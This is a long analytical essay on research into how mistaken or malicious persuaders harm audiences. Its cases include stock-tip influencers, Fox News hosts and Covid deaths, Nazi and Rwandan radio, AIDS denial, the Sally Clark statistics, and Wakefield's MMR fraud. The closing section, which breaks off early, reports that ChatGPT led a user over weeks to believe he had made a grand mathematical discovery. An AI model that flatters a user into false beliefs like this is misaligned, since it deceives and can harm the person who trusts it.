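An algorithm rated each post as positive, neutral or negative about a stock. The researchers then calculated the stock's abnormal return over the next 20 trading days, which is its return beyond what its exposure to standard risks would predict. If someone praises a stock that then does 3% better than expected, and criticises another that then does 1% better than expected, the first tip scores +3% and the second −1%, for an average of +1%.

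These averages are very noisy. The median user's score was −0.37% a month, with a typical margin of error (one standard error) of almost 3 percentage points. Kakhbod and colleagues therefore treated each person's score as

$$\text{measured skill} = \text{true skill} + \text{luck}$$

and looked for the mixture of skilled, unskilled and "antiskilled" people that would best reproduce all the scores together. Skilled people's tips really do beat the market, unskilled people's make no difference, and antiskilled people's lose money.

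| Group | Share of users | Average abnormal return per month |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled | 28% | +2.6% |
| Unskilled | 16% | 0% |
| Antiskilled | 56% | −2.3% |

Kakhbod and colleagues calculated that betting against the antiskilled would have earned an abnormal return of 1.2% a month.

The average of −2.3% is misleading about the typical antiskilled person. In a later version, Kakhbod and colleagues estimate that 9% of all users lose, on average, about 9% a month, while another 46% lose only about 1.2%. Their fitted curve implies that about a third of that larger group lose less than half a percent a month, which is hard to distinguish from having no skill. The method also describes users as a group much better than it judges individuals, with fewer than 3% of users unambiguously skilled.

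The share of skilled authors also varies by platform. Kakhbod and colleagues cite similar estimates that 56% of authors on Seeking Alpha, where editors select contributors, are skilled, compared with 94% of professional analysts.

### Why the unskilled had more followers

Kakhbod and colleagues counted each person's followers in February 2018, more than a year after the last posts in the study. People who were more likely to be skilled had fewer followers than those who were more likely to be unskilled or antiskilled. The differences were modest. By their estimate, someone with a 55% chance of being skilled had about a third fewer followers than someone with a 4% chance, and this measure of skill explained less than 1% of the variation in follower counts. The median user had ten followers, so most of the people studied had little influence.

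Kakhbod and colleagues first emphasised that investors follow people who share their habits, such as buying stocks that have just gone up. Their 2025 version emphasises engagement instead. On this account, followers enjoy frequent, optimistic posts, and less skilled people supply more of them. In the model, influencers post more as their following grows, which brings in still more followers. This is a form of selection by assent in which attention replaces agreement. But the simulation assumes that each follower is worth 50% more to a bad influencer than to a good one, so it shows how bad advisers could win if they had that advantage, but doesn't establish that they have it.

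Posting often does go with popularity, as 1% more posts went with about 0.7% more followers. This creates a problem for the main result, because posting often also changes how the method classifies people. Take someone whose tips earned the median return of −0.37% a month. Applying the fitted model to that score gives these chances:

| Record | Skilled | Unskilled | Antiskilled |
|---|---|---|---|
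| Imprecise (standard error of 9.6 points) | 28% | 18% | 54% |
| Precise (standard error of 0.9 points) | 16% | 27% | 57% |

The tips are equally bad in both rows. When a person's record is imprecise, the model's estimate of their skill stays closer to the average for everyone. A longer record usually gives a more precise score, so frequent posters will tend to look less skilled than occasional posters with the same poor returns. If frequent posters also attract more followers, the less skilled will appear more popular even if followers ignore skill.

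The raw returns fit this explanation, since they showed no relationship with the number of followers, but so much luck in the scores could hide a real one. The safest conclusion is that accuracy didn't help people gain a following on StockTwits, though it is much less certain whether inaccuracy helped them.

Kakhbod and colleagues suggest that users could have told who was skilled but ignored the signs. But past results would have been a poor guide. One extra percentage point of estimated skill before 2016 predicted only 0.09 points more afterwards, and raw returns did not predict later performance. The later version of the paper reports stronger persistence, but it compares the first year with the whole period, including that first year.

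### Whether followers act on the advice

Kakhbod and colleagues found that when antiskilled people posted positively about a stock, small investors bought more of it, relative to what they sold, on the next trading day. Negative posts had the opposite effect. Posts by skilled people made no clear difference.

These figures cover small investors across the whole market, not the accounts of people who followed the influencers. Small investors and antiskilled influencers both tend to chase rising prices, so both might have been reacting to the same rise. The researchers allowed for news, trading volume and earlier buying, but not for the stock's own recent returns. UNSW BusinessThink's *What is the hidden cost of investment advice on social media?* describes research by Dominik Papies that found a similar pattern in videos. The recommended stocks had beaten the market before the video came out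 and did worse than the market afterwards.

Hull and Qi, in *The Impact of Finfluencers on Retail Investment*, have better evidence on whether followers copy. They studied 5.7 million trades on a Nordic platform that makes every user's trades public. The platform automatically signs new users up to follow a changing, almost random set of investors, so newcomers' tastes don't determine whom they follow at first. Following someone raised the overlap between their holdings and the follower's by 3.8 percentage points, roughly doubling it. The overlap in sales rose by 4.6 points and in purchases by only 0.3. Followers copied selectively, taking up index funds but not risky products that use borrowed money.

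On this platform, better investors had larger audiences. Among popular investors who joined in the same year, those with the top performance rating had about 26% more followers than those with the lowest, and those with middle ratings fell in between. One likely reason is that the platform rates everyone's returns and displays their trades, so followers get feedback that television viewers lack. However, Hull and Qi measured ratings and followers at the same time, and a good past return can be luck. The Nordic and American platforms also differ in many ways, so the comparison only suggests that showing people's records helps.

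Investors could be popular without being good, even though their records were public. The 100 most popular investors had an average rating of 0.94 on a scale from 0 to 3. Those with disclosed ties to the company that runs the platform traded more and held more of its products, but didn't earn better returns for the risk they took.

### Psychopathic traits and leadership

The best-known evidence on bad character concerns leaders. *Shall We Serve the Dark Lords?* (Landay, Harms and Credé, 2019) combined 92 samples of people with different levels of psychopathic tendencies, such as boldness, callousness and poor self-control. Most people have these tendencies to some degree, and few who score fairly high would count as psychopaths.

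People with stronger psychopathic tendencies were slightly more likely to become leaders, but slightly less effective as leaders. They were also less likely to lead by inspiring and developing their followers, and this link was clearer than the other two. Men with stronger tendencies were slightly more likely to become leaders and slightly more effective, while women with stronger tendencies were less effective and about as likely as other women to become leaders.

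These relationships are weak. A correlation of 0.1, which researchers usually call small, explains only 1% of the variation. The data therefore give little support to the popular idea that psychopathic traits get people to the top, or to the hope that organisations keep such people out.

Correlations like these also can't show what causes what. Callous people may seek power, power may make people callous, or competitive firms may both attract callous people and promote staff quickly. Effectiveness is hard to measure independently because it often means a rating by a boss or a subordinate, and a manipulative leader may be good at getting high ratings. Most importantly, a leader can be effective and still do harm. A fraudster who runs an efficient company does more harm than one whose company fails in its first month.

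## Natural experiments on broadcasters and political speakers

Field data can show that a bad adviser has many followers, but not how the adviser affects them, because people choose whom to listen to. If viewers of a television host who plays down a disease die of it more often, the host may have misled them, or people who worry little about disease may have preferred that host from the start. A randomised experiment could distinguish these explanations, but it would be unethical to broadcast calls for murder to randomly chosen villages.

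Researchers therefore look for natural experiments, in which an accident unrelated to people's existing beliefs, such as a hill blocking a radio signal, determines who hears a speaker. Comparing people who heard the speaker with people who didn't then comes close to a real experiment, provided the accident didn't affect them in any other way.

### Two hosts on the same network

In early 2020, the two most-watched cable news programmes in the United States were *Hannity* and *Tucker Carlson Tonight*, which ran back to back on Fox News. They had covered similar topics in similar ways during 2019, but their hosts disagreed about the coronavirus. Tucker Carlson warned from late January that it was a serious threat. Sean Hannity hardly mentioned it for most of February, then played it down and accused Democrats of using it as a political weapon. By mid-March, he too was treating it as serious.

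In *Opinions as Facts*, Bursztyn, Rao and colleagues (2022) surveyed 1,045 Fox News viewers aged 55 or older about when they had started taking precautions, such as washing their hands more or avoiding large events. Hannity's viewers said they had started four or five days later than viewers of other Fox programmes, and Carlson's viewers three or four days earlier. But people may misremember dates, and cautious people may have preferred Carlson.

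To get around this, the researchers used differences in when people watch television. Suppose that in two counties, 10 more households in every 100 have the television on during Hannity's hour than during Carlson's. If Fox has 30% of the audience in one county and 10% in the other, about three of those extra households will watch Hannity in the first county and about one in the second. The researchers controlled for viewing hours and for Fox's popularity separately, so their estimate depended only on the combination of the two. They also measured viewing hours among people who weren't watching Fox, and Fox's popularity at other times of the evening, so that Hannity's own popularity in a county wouldn't affect the result.

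Where Hannity's audience was one standard deviation larger relative to Carlson's, Covid-19 deaths were an estimated 26% higher by 28 March, 38% higher by 4 April and 33% higher by 11 April. The last estimate was significant only at the 10% level, so the difference may have disappeared by then.

A simpler comparison of counties, adjusted for their other characteristics, showed only 4% more deaths by 28 March and 9% more by 11 April. Bursztyn and colleagues suggest that errors in measuring audiences shrank these estimates. They also note that viewing hours affected Hannity's audience more in older counties, where the virus may have done more damage. Both explanations are plausible, but the estimates differ so much that the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

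The main challenge is that viewing hours might affect deaths in some other way, for example by changing which other Fox programmes people watched. The timing makes an unrelated cause less likely. The difference between the hosts' coverage peaked in mid-February, and the difference in viewers' precautions peaked about two weeks later. The effect on cases followed two weeks after that, and the effect on deaths another two weeks later. A permanent difference between counties, such as worse hospitals, wouldn't produce effects that rise and fall on this schedule. But the study only compares the two hosts, so it doesn't show how far Hannity's programme caused deaths and how far Carlson's prevented them.

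Bursztyn and colleagues also tested whether viewers treat such programmes as sources of fact. They offered about 1,000 regular viewers of Fox News or its left-leaning rival MSNBC a prize for correctly guessing a statistic, such as the unemployment rate at some past date. Participants could first watch one clip from that week, from either a news or an opinion programme. About 75% of Fox viewers and 60% of MSNBC viewers chose the opinion clip, and raising the prize from $10 to $100 made no difference. Both networks had argued in court that reasonable viewers wouldn't take their opinion hosts' statements literally.

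### Hitler's speeches

Adolf Hitler's rise seems to show the power of oratory. After Bavaria lifted its ban on his public speaking in March 1927, he made 455 public appearances in six years, before crowds totalling at least 4.5 million. The Nazi vote rose from under 3% in 1928 to over 37% in July 1932.

Selb and Munzert (2018), in *Examining a Most Likely Case for Strong Campaign Effects*, tested whether the speeches caused the rise. Hitler's staff chose the venues deliberately, so this isn't a true natural experiment. The researchers tried to make up for that by estimating each county's chance of a visit from its number of voters, its earlier Nazi vote, its distance from an airfield and similar facts. They then paired each visited county with an unvisited one that had been about equally likely to get a visit, and calculated

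$$\text{effect} = \text{change in Nazi vote where he spoke} - \text{change in its pair}.$$

If the vote rose by 15 points in a visited county and by 14 in its pair, the estimated effect would be one point.

Most of the estimates were within one percentage point of zero, and hardly any were statistically significant. The estimate for July 1932, when the Nazis made their greatest gains, was negative. Without the pairing, the estimates would have been lower, because Hitler tended to speak in large towns where the Nazis were gaining less.

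The exception was the presidential runoff of April 1932. President Paul von Hindenburg had limited the campaign to six days and did not campaign himself, while Hitler flew around the country and made 21 appearances. His appearances seem to have won him some votes, but far too few to beat Hindenburg.

These results fit Hugo Mercier's argument that people are not gullible, but they can't rule out a modest effect on listeners. Suppose 10,000 people hear a speech in a county with 100,000 voters, and one listener in twenty switches to the Nazis. The party's share of the electorate would rise by half a point, probably too little for this method to detect. At that rate, crowds totaling 4.5 million would have produced 225,000 new Nazi voters in an electorate of about 41 million, so the speeches would explain very little of the party's rise.

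A more serious problem is that speeches may have influenced people far from the venues. Selb and Munzert excluded counties near each venue from the comparison and argue that the Nazis had too little access to newspapers and radio to spread their message much further. They accept that speeches may have helped the party in other ways, such as raising money and recruiting members.

### Radio before and after the Nazis controlled it

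German radio carried almost no politics until 1929, when the government began to broadcast political news that favoured itself. It kept the Nazis almost entirely off the air until Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933. In the five weeks before the March election, Hitler spoke on the radio 16 times, and his party kept nearly all its rivals off the air.

Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues (2015), in *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany*, compared districts with strong and weak radio signals, which they calculated from the position and power of the transmitters and the terrain in between. The same signal carried opposite messages at different times, so its effect should have reversed, and it did:

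| Election | Whom radio favoured | Actual Nazi vote | Estimated vote without radio |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 1930 | The government | 18.2% | 22.3% |
| March 1933 | The Nazis | 43.9% | 41.0% |

Pro-Nazi radio therefore accounted for about a quarter of the party's gain since the November 1932 election. The average district had only about 27 radio subscriptions per 100 households in 1933. If only those households had heard the broadcasts, radio's overall effect of 2.9 points would mean an effect of about 11 points among them. The real effect per listener was probably smaller, since neighbours often listened together.

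Engineers placed transmitters to reach as many people as possible, so districts with good reception were more urban and differed in other ways. Much of Germany is too flat for hills to create enough chance variation in reception, so the study relies heavily on distance from transmitters. Adena and colleagues controlled for population, distance to large cities and earlier voting. They also ran 120 checks on elections from before radio became political. Ten showed an apparent effect of radio at the 10% significance level, and chance alone would produce about 12, which is reassuring about the 1930 result. The March 1933 election is harder to interpret because Hitler's government was also arresting Communist leaders and terrorising opponents. If it did this more thoroughly in places with good reception, some of the apparent effect of radio was due to intimidation.

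The effect of propaganda also depended on what listeners already believed. In German towns where people had massacred their Jewish neighbours during the Black Death of 1348–50, Nazi radio increased both the number of antisemitic letters that residents sent to the newspaper *Der Stürmer* and the number of Jews deported before 1942. Those deportations depended largely on denunciations by ordinary Germans. In towns that had had a Jewish community but little history of antisemitism, radio reduced both letters and deportations. The propaganda also worked better where extreme nationalists had won more votes in 1924, a more recent measure of opinion than a medieval massacre.

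The reversal suggests that radio changed some people's minds. If it had only let antisemites know that nobody would punish them, it might have had no effect in tolerant towns, but it shouldn't have made people there less willing to denounce Jews.

The findings on speeches and radio are compatible. Before 1933, Hitler competed with many other speakers, and broadcasts on radio, the most powerful medium, opposed him. Selb and Munzert conclude that Nazi propaganda became fully effective only as the party took control of the state and the media. The 1930 result also shows that one-sided broadcasting can work against extremists.

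### Hate radio in Rwanda

In 1994, Hutu extremists who had seized power in Rwanda organised the killing of at least 500,000 members of the Tutsi minority. A popular radio station, RTLM, called for the extermination of the Tutsi and described the killing as self-defence.

Rwanda is hilly, and neighbouring villages could differ in radio reception because a hill stood between one of them and the transmitter. Yanagizawa-Drott (2014), in *Propaganda and Conflict*, used these differences to compare 1,065 villages. He measured participation in the genocide by the number of people local courts later prosecuted for violence committed during it. Villages with full reception had 62–69% more prosecutions than villages with none.

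Militia violence also rose in villages within 10 kilometres of others with good reception. Adding these effects together, he attributed about 51,000 perpetrators to the station, or 10% of the total. About 22,000 of them belonged to or worked with militias and other organised groups, or 29% of everyone prosecuted for organised violence. The other 29,000 or so were 7% of those prosecuted for individual violence. Most of the effect on militias came from the spread between villages, which fits interviews suggesting that the broadcasts persuaded a few local leaders who then recruited others face to face.

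The estimate of 51,000 is imprecise, and the true number could be much smaller. The effect on individual violence was significant only at the 10% level, and the lower end of the confidence interval for the spread of militia violence was about a quarter of the main estimate.

Critics have also pointed out that people who could receive a station did not necessarily listen to it. There are no data on who listened to RTLM, and on average only about a third of households owned a radio. Without detailed knowledge of how Rwandans used radio, it is hard to say how many killers heard the broadcasts or learned of them from someone else. This is a good reason to doubt the account of how the station influenced people, but less clearly a reason to doubt that it had an effect, since reception should have made no difference if hardly anyone had listened.

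The hills could also have affected the violence in other ways, for instance by making a village harder for militias to reach, so Yanagizawa-Drott controlled for altitude, ruggedness and distance to roads and towns. He also checked reception of Radio Rwanda, a government station that was much less extreme than RTLM, and found no effect on violence. Prosecutions are an imperfect measure of killing, but a separate household survey showed more deaths among the children of women who had lived in villages with RTLM reception.

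Some of what RTLM broadcast was true. The station made clear that the authorities wouldn't punish anyone for killing Tutsis or taking their property, and that Hutus who refused to join in might be killed themselves. A man who joined a massacre after hearing this may have believed nothing false. The 51,000 therefore includes people whom the station frightened or tempted, as well as those who believed its lies about a Tutsi conspiracy.

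### Why most campaigns persuade so little

Ordinary election campaigns have much weaker effects. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments on American campaigns in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018). Their best estimate was that advertising and contact with voters had, on average, no effect on which candidate people chose in a general election. Campaigns sometimes persuaded people they contacted long before the election, but the effect faded. They also had some success when they took great care to find persuadable voters and the opposing candidate held unusually unpopular positions.

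Later evidence suggests that the average may not apply generally. In survey experiments during the 2020 presidential race, Kalla and Broockman found that information about Joe Biden moved voters more than information about Donald Trump, whom they already knew well. Hackenburg and colleagues' AI systems also changed political opinions, but on single issues and with no opponent to interrupt.

The best-supported explanation for the difference is that broadcasters and speakers persuade more people when the audience doesn't hear the other side, even if someone is broadcasting it. In an American general election, each side's advertising tends to cancel out the other's. German radio had clear effects when one side controlled it, and Hitler's speeches seem to have won votes only when his opponent did not go out to campaign. Fox News had rivals, but relatively few of its viewers also followed other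 news sources.

Trust probably matters too. Hannity's viewers had been watching him for years before he discussed the coronavirus. Rwandans regarded RTLM as a credible source of news and were suspicious of Radio Rwanda. A station can earn trust by being useful in an emergency and later abuse it. On the morning after the president's assassination in April 1994, RTLM reported on the situation while Radio Rwanda apparently played only classical music.

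The evidence that repetition makes a speaker more persuasive is weaker. Hannity was on air every weeknight and RTLM broadcast throughout the genocide, while two thirds of the counties and towns near Hitler's speeches had only one visit between elections. But places with three or more visits showed no larger effect. Repetition may help a trusted speaker but do little for one about whom most people have already made up their minds.

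The effect of persuasion also depends on what people are being persuaded to do. Voters have usually formed their preferences over years, and have weeks to forget an advertisement before they vote. In February 2020, most people had no settled opinion about the coronavirus, and putting off precautions took no effort. Delay was also dangerous. Bursztyn and colleagues cite an estimate that imposing stay-at-home orders and similar measures one week earlier could have prevented about half of early American deaths, though washing hands and avoiding crowds would have done less.

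A modest amount of persuasion can cause great harm. In the survey of older Fox viewers, people who watched Hannity were 11 percentage points less likely than viewers of other Fox programmes to have changed their behaviour before March. If that were true of his whole audience of 4.2 million, about 470,000 people delayed changing their behaviour because of him. That many votes would have been about 0.3% of the total in the 2020 presidential election. But someone who catches a virus can infect people who never watch television, and a militia leader can recruit men who never heard the radio. A head of government may need to persuade only a few officials, as South Africa's AIDS policy illustrates.

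None of these studies varied trust, repetition, opposition and urgency separately, so we can't say how much each contributed. Researchers study dictators and genocides because the harm was extreme, so Kalla and Broockman's average is a better guide to what an ordinary persuader can expect.

### Mistaken and malicious speakers

The founders of RTLM were malicious. An international tribunal found them guilty of instigating genocide, and one of them, Ferdinand Nahimana, had written editorials and given journalists scripts to read. Nazi leaders were malicious too. When they gained control of radio, Joseph Goebbels, soon to be propaganda minister, wrote in his diary, "We shall stage a masterpiece of propaganda." Many Nazis may have sincerely believed what they said about Jews, in which case they were mistaken as well as malicious.

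Hannity is the closest example of a poor judge of truth, but the record doesn't show what he privately believed. For much of February, news organisations, politicians of both parties and even Anthony Fauci, a leading government expert on infectious diseases, suggested that the virus would probably be contained, so Hannity's early silence was a common misjudgement. It is harder to explain why he still played down the threat in early March, after most other programmes had changed their coverage. He may have been sincerely wrong, or he may have cared more about defending the president than about whether the danger was real.

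Carlson judged this threat better than most of his colleagues, but he wasn't reliable about everything. Bursztyn and colleagues note that he later gave airtime to a virologist who alleged that the Chinese Communist Party had created the virus as a weapon, and that in September 2020 he called climate change a liberal invention. A viewer who had learned to trust him in February, for good reason, would have been easier to mislead in September.

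## Case histories from medicine, the courts and chatbots

Researchers can use case histories to trace one false claim from its source to the people it harmed. They can't do this with natural experiments, which can measure the average effect of a broadcast on a large audience. The four cases involve a president, an expert witness, a medical researcher and a chatbot. They differ in how honest the persuader was and in how many people had to believe the persuader before anyone was harmed.

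### The denial that HIV causes AIDS

From 1987, the American molecular biologist Peter Duesberg argued that HIV was harmless and that drug use, malnutrition and even AIDS medicines caused AIDS. He was known for his research on retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, so he seemed qualified to judge. But *Questioning the HIV-AIDS Hypothesis* points out that none of the prominent deniers it names, including Duesberg and the Nobel laureate Kary Mullis, had ever worked with HIV or AIDS. Competence in one field need not carry over to another, and Duesberg's field was so close to HIV research that an outsider could easily miss the difference.

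Thabo Mbeki, who became president of South Africa in 1999, came across these ideas in a newspaper. According to *A socio-political history of South Africa's National Health Insurance*, acquaintances showed him an article by a magistrate with no medical training, who had borrowed his arguments from American deniers. Mbeki announced that zidovudine, a drug that helps stop mothers passing HIV to their babies, was toxic and that the government wouldn't provide it. He then questioned whether HIV caused AIDS, and appointed Duesberg to an advisory panel. His health minister, Manto Tshabalala-Msimang, recommended lemon juice, beetroot and garlic.

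The evidence against the AIDS denialists was already strong. HIV met the traditional tests for whether a microbe causes a disease, and randomised trials had shown that zidovudine protected babies and that its benefits far outweighed its side effects. According to *"Make America Healthy Again" will make the world sicker*, more than 5,000 scientists and clinicians signed a declaration that HIV causes AIDS, but Mbeki's government dismissed the declaration.

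Mbeki was probably sincere. The Harvard School of Public Health reports that he called the drugs an effort by the West to weaken his country, and such suspicions came easily to people who had lived under apartheid. But his belief was also convenient, because it gave him a scientific reason for what his government was already doing. The magistrate had written his article to defend an earlier health minister who was resisting the drugs.

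Mbeki also didn't need to convince many people. A president who controls the health department can withhold a drug from patients who think he is wrong. The national drug regulator and the Medical Research Council might have resisted, but *AIDS and the scientific governance of medicine in post-apartheid South Africa* (Nattrass, 2008) reports that both came under the health department and suffered political interference. *AIDS Policy in Post-Apartheid South Africa* (Nattrass, 2005) attributes the successful opposition to campaigners, critics inside Mbeki's party and a constitutional court ruling that the state must provide drugs to protect babies. *Long live Zackie* describes how the main campaign group argued about access to the drugs and mostly avoided the debate about what causes AIDS. A public treatment programme finally began in 2004.

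### Counting the deaths in South Africa

The best-known estimate of the harm comes from Chigwedere, Seage and colleagues (2008), in *Estimating the Lost Benefits of Antiretroviral Drug Use in South Africa*. For each year they calculated

$$\text{lives lost} = \text{AIDS deaths} \times (\text{feasible coverage} - \text{actual coverage}),$$

where coverage is the share of people needing treatment who got it.

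| Year | AIDS deaths | Actual coverage | Feasible coverage | Lives lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 270,000 | 3% | 5% | 5,400 |
| 2001 | 270,000 | 3% | 10% | 18,900 |
| 2002 | 290,000 | 3% | 20% | 49,300 |
| 2003 | 290,000 | 3% | 30% | 78,300 |
| 2004 | 320,000 | 10% | 40% | 96,000 |
| 2005 | 320,000 | 23% | 50% | 86,400 |
| Total | | | | 334,300 |

A "lost life" here means an early death. Chigwedere and colleagues assumed that treatment would have given each patient another 6.7 years on average, for a total of 2.2 million years of life lost. They did a similar calculation for pregnant women and estimated that about 35,000 babies were born with preventable HIV infections.

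The total depends almost entirely on the column for feasible coverage, which is a judgement about what South Africa could have achieved. Chigwedere and colleagues called their figure of 50% by 2005 conservative, because Botswana reached 85% and Namibia 71%. But those countries are much smaller, and South Africa had about 5.5 million infected people. The total drops to 226,800 if South Africa could have reached only 40%, and rises to 503,300 if it could have matched Namibia.

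The death counts are also doubtful. They came from the United Nations AIDS programme, whose estimates for South Africa were too high according to Johnson, May and colleagues (2017), in *Estimating the impact of antiretroviral treatment on adult mortality trends*. Johnson and colleagues fitted their model to South Africa's registered deaths and found that adult HIV deaths peaked at 231,000 in 2006. Chigwedere and colleagues had used 320,000 for 2005. Reducing each year's deaths in that proportion would lower the total to about 240,000, or to about 164,000 with the lower coverage as well. This correction is rough because Johnson and colleagues counted only adults.

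Nattrass used the Western Cape, a South African province that defied the national policy, as her comparison instead of neighbouring countries. She estimated that if the whole country had provided the drugs at the same rate as the province, it could have prevented 343,000 deaths and 171,000 infections between 1999 and 2007. The Western Cape is richer than most of the country, so this may also be optimistic. Her estimate of deaths is close to the earlier one partly by coincidence, because the two cover different periods.

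All these figures measure the effect of delay, which denial only partly caused. The government was resisting the drugs before Mbeki read about Duesberg, and any government would have had to find money and train staff. But Mbeki's government also restricted a drug that its maker had offered free, and obstructed a $72 million international grant to one province, so cost can't be the whole explanation. A six-figure death toll from the delay seems well supported, but nobody has worked out how much shorter the delay would have been if Mbeki had never doubted the science.

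### The statistics in Sally Clark's trial

A wrong belief about probability can do harm on a much smaller scale. In November 1999, an English jury convicted the solicitor Sally Clark, by ten votes to two, of murdering her baby sons Christopher and Harry. The Court of Appeal's *R v Clark* (2003) describes the evidence of Sir Roy Meadow, an eminent paediatrician who appeared for the prosecution. A government-funded study had put the risk of a cot death at 1 in 8,543 for families like the Clarks, who didn't smoke, had a wage earner and didn't have a very young mother. Asked about the risk of two, Meadow multiplied:

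$$\frac{1}{8{,}543} \times \frac{1}{8{,}543} \approx \frac{1}{73{,}000{,}000}.$$

He told the jury that this would happen by chance about once in a hundred years. He compared it to backing an 80-to-1 winner of the Grand National four years running, although by his own method the chance of four such wins is about 1 in 41 million.

The correct calculation is

$$P(\text{two cot deaths}) = P(\text{first}) \times P(\text{second} \mid \text{first}).$$

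Squaring the probability assumes that the two deaths are independent, meaning that a family that has already lost one baby is at no more risk than any similar family. The Royal Statistical Society's *Letter from the President to the Lord Chancellor* (2002) called the calculation invalid because nobody had offered evidence of independence and there were strong reasons to doubt it. Unknown genetic or environmental factors might make some families more vulnerable. If, hypothetically, a first death raised the risk of a second to 1 in 500, the chance of two would be about 1 in 4.3 million.

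It is a separate mistake to read 1 in 73 million as the chance that Clark was innocent, as some newspapers did. Lawyers call this the prosecutor's fallacy. Even a correct figure would only give the chance that a family picked in advance would suffer two cot deaths. The jurors already knew that two babies had died, and had to compare the possible explanations. Suppose that a mother murders two babies in one such family in 500 million, which is again invented. If murder and cot death were the only possibilities, the chance of two cot deaths, before considering any medical evidence, would be

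$$\frac{1/73{,}000{,}000}{1/73{,}000{,}000 + 1/500{,}000{,}000} \approx 87\%.$$

So even if Meadow's number had been right, Clark could still have been more likely innocent than guilty. The rate of double murder would have to be estimated from data on double murders, because squaring the rate of single murders would repeat his error. The statistician Philip Dawid wrote in *Statistics and Law* (2004) that influential people on both sides of the case relied on dubious statistical arguments.

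The High Court later held that Meadow's evidence was mistaken but given in good faith, according to *Meadow v General Medical Council*. Mondaq's *I'm an expert get me out of here* adds that the judge thought his misunderstanding was common and easy to make. Meadow told the court that the figure of 1 in 73 million was in the study's own report, for which he was writing a preface. CAUSEweb's *I was quoting the statistics, I wasn't pretending to be a statisitcian* takes its title from his defence. In 2006 the appeal judges agreed by a majority that he was not guilty of serious professional misconduct, but they also ruled that expert witnesses can face professional discipline for their evidence, according to the Judicial Communications Office's *Media summary of Judgment* (2006).

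The case is unusual because so many checks were in place. One of the report's four editors testified for the defence that simply squaring the figure was wrong, and the judge told the jury that courts don't convict people on statistics. But Clark's lawyers hadn't objected to the evidence, and the jury saw the report's table without the surrounding text, which warned against assuming that a second death meant maltreatment. The Court of Appeal later suspected that, despite these checks, the racing comparison had a major effect on the jurors.

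The judges at Clark's first appeal, in 2000, accepted that the figure didn't help to decide whether the deaths were natural. They still upheld the convictions because they thought the rest of the case against her was overwhelming. There was reason to distrust the figure from the start, because Clark had received advice through a national scheme for parents who had lost a baby to cot death. The judges in 2003 pointed out that the scheme would have been wasted effort if a second death were really a 1 in 73 million event.

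### What freed Sally Clark

Sally Clark's appeal succeeded in January 2003 mainly because Alan Williams, the pathologist who examined both boys, had never disclosed laboratory results showing bacteria in the fluid around Harry's brain and spine. An expert who saw the results concluded that an infection had probably killed Harry. The bad statistics, which people often remember as the reason she went free, were only the second ground, and the judges heard little argument about them. The judges added that, if argued fully, the statistics would in all probability have been "a quite distinct basis" for allowing the appeal.

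Williams may have done more damage than Meadow. The judges thought he too was sincere. He left out the results because he had decided they didn't matter, an approach the judges summed up as "If I can discount it, nobody else need consider it". He is a real example of the doctor in the formal models who passes on only the evidence he finds convincing. The jurors asked whether there were any blood tests for Harry, and the answers they got were accurate but didn't mention the bacteria.

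Clark spent more than three years in prison and died in March 2007 of acute alcohol intoxication. Understanding Uncertainty says the experience seems to have done her lasting damage. Jurors don't give reasons, so nobody can tell how much of that harm came from a bad number, a withheld laboratory report or the disputed medical evidence.

### Andrew Wakefield and the MMR vaccine

Meadow and Williams made honest mistakes, but Andrew Wakefield, a researcher at the Royal Free Hospital in London, added misconduct to a weak argument. In February 1998 he and twelve colleagues published a paper in *The Lancet* about 12 children with bowel disease and developmental problems, mostly autism. In eight cases, parents or doctors had linked the start of the problems to the combined vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella (MMR). Wakefield and his colleagues acknowledged in the paper that they hadn't proved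 a connection, but at a press conference he recommended giving the three vaccines separately.

Twelve selected children would have been weak evidence even if every detail had been right. About nine in ten British children had the vaccine, usually early in their second year, which is also when many parents first notice signs of autism. Thousands of families would therefore have seen the signs follow the vaccine by coincidence. Testing the claim requires comparing vaccinated children with unvaccinated ones. Anders Hviid and colleagues did this in 2019 with 657,461 Danish children and found no increase in autism among the vaccinated.

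The journalist Brian Deer found that Wakefield had been working for a lawyer preparing to sue vaccine manufacturers, and that the paper's descriptions of the children didn't match their medical records. In 2010 the General Medical Council, which regulates British doctors, found Wakefield guilty of dishonesty, including about how the children were recruited, and struck him off. *The Lancet* retracted the paper that year, and the *British Medical Journal* called it fraudulent in 2011. Wakefield has denied fraud and still defends his claims. He may well believe them, since a person can misreport evidence for a conclusion he thinks is true.

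The claim was persuasive in large part because of its scientific standing. Parents who would have ignored a pamphlet took notice of a leading journal and a teaching hospital. Journal reviewers generally trust the patient descriptions they are given, so they were badly placed to catch this kind of dishonesty. Many reporters then gave the two sides similar space. In Weatherall and colleagues' model, a similarly even-handed journalist slows the spread of the truth.

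In England, the share of children who had received MMR by their second birthday fell from about 92% in the mid-1990s to 80% in 2003–04. Some of that fall might have happened anyway, since uptake of the diphtheria vaccine, which nobody was linking to autism, also fell over roughly the same years, from about 96% to 94%. Subtracting that two-point fall leaves a drop of about ten percentage points that was specific to MMR.

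Those ten points are the effect of the whole scare, and Wakefield was only part of it. Much of the fall came after 2000, when newspaper coverage was heaviest and the prime minister, Tony Blair, would not say whether his baby son had been vaccinated. Ten points could also be an underestimate, if frightened parents avoided other vaccines too. Some of the children without MMR had separate vaccines from private clinics, so they weren't all unprotected.

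The rise in measles is harder still to attribute to Wakefield. Confirmed cases in England and Wales rose from 56 in 1998 to more than 1,300 in 2008, and many of the patients were children who had missed the vaccine during the scare. But France had about 15,000 cases in 2011, although fears about autism had not caused a comparable collapse in confidence there. Uptake in England recovered to above 90%, then slipped again in the 2010s, this time along with uptake of other childhood vaccines. Hard-to-reach clinics, missed appointments and a more general distrust also help explain later outbreaks, so Wakefield should not be blamed for every one.

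### Allan Brooks and ChatGPT

ChatGPT persuaded Allan Brooks, a 47-year-old corporate recruiter near Toronto, in private conversation, whereas the other three persuaders reached their victims through a government, a court or a newspaper. In May 2025 Brooks asked it a question about the number pi. Over the next three weeks he spent about 300 hours talking with it and came to believe he had discovered a mathematical theory that could break encryption and power a levitation beam. He had no history of mental illness, according to DT Next's reprint of a *New York Times* investigation.

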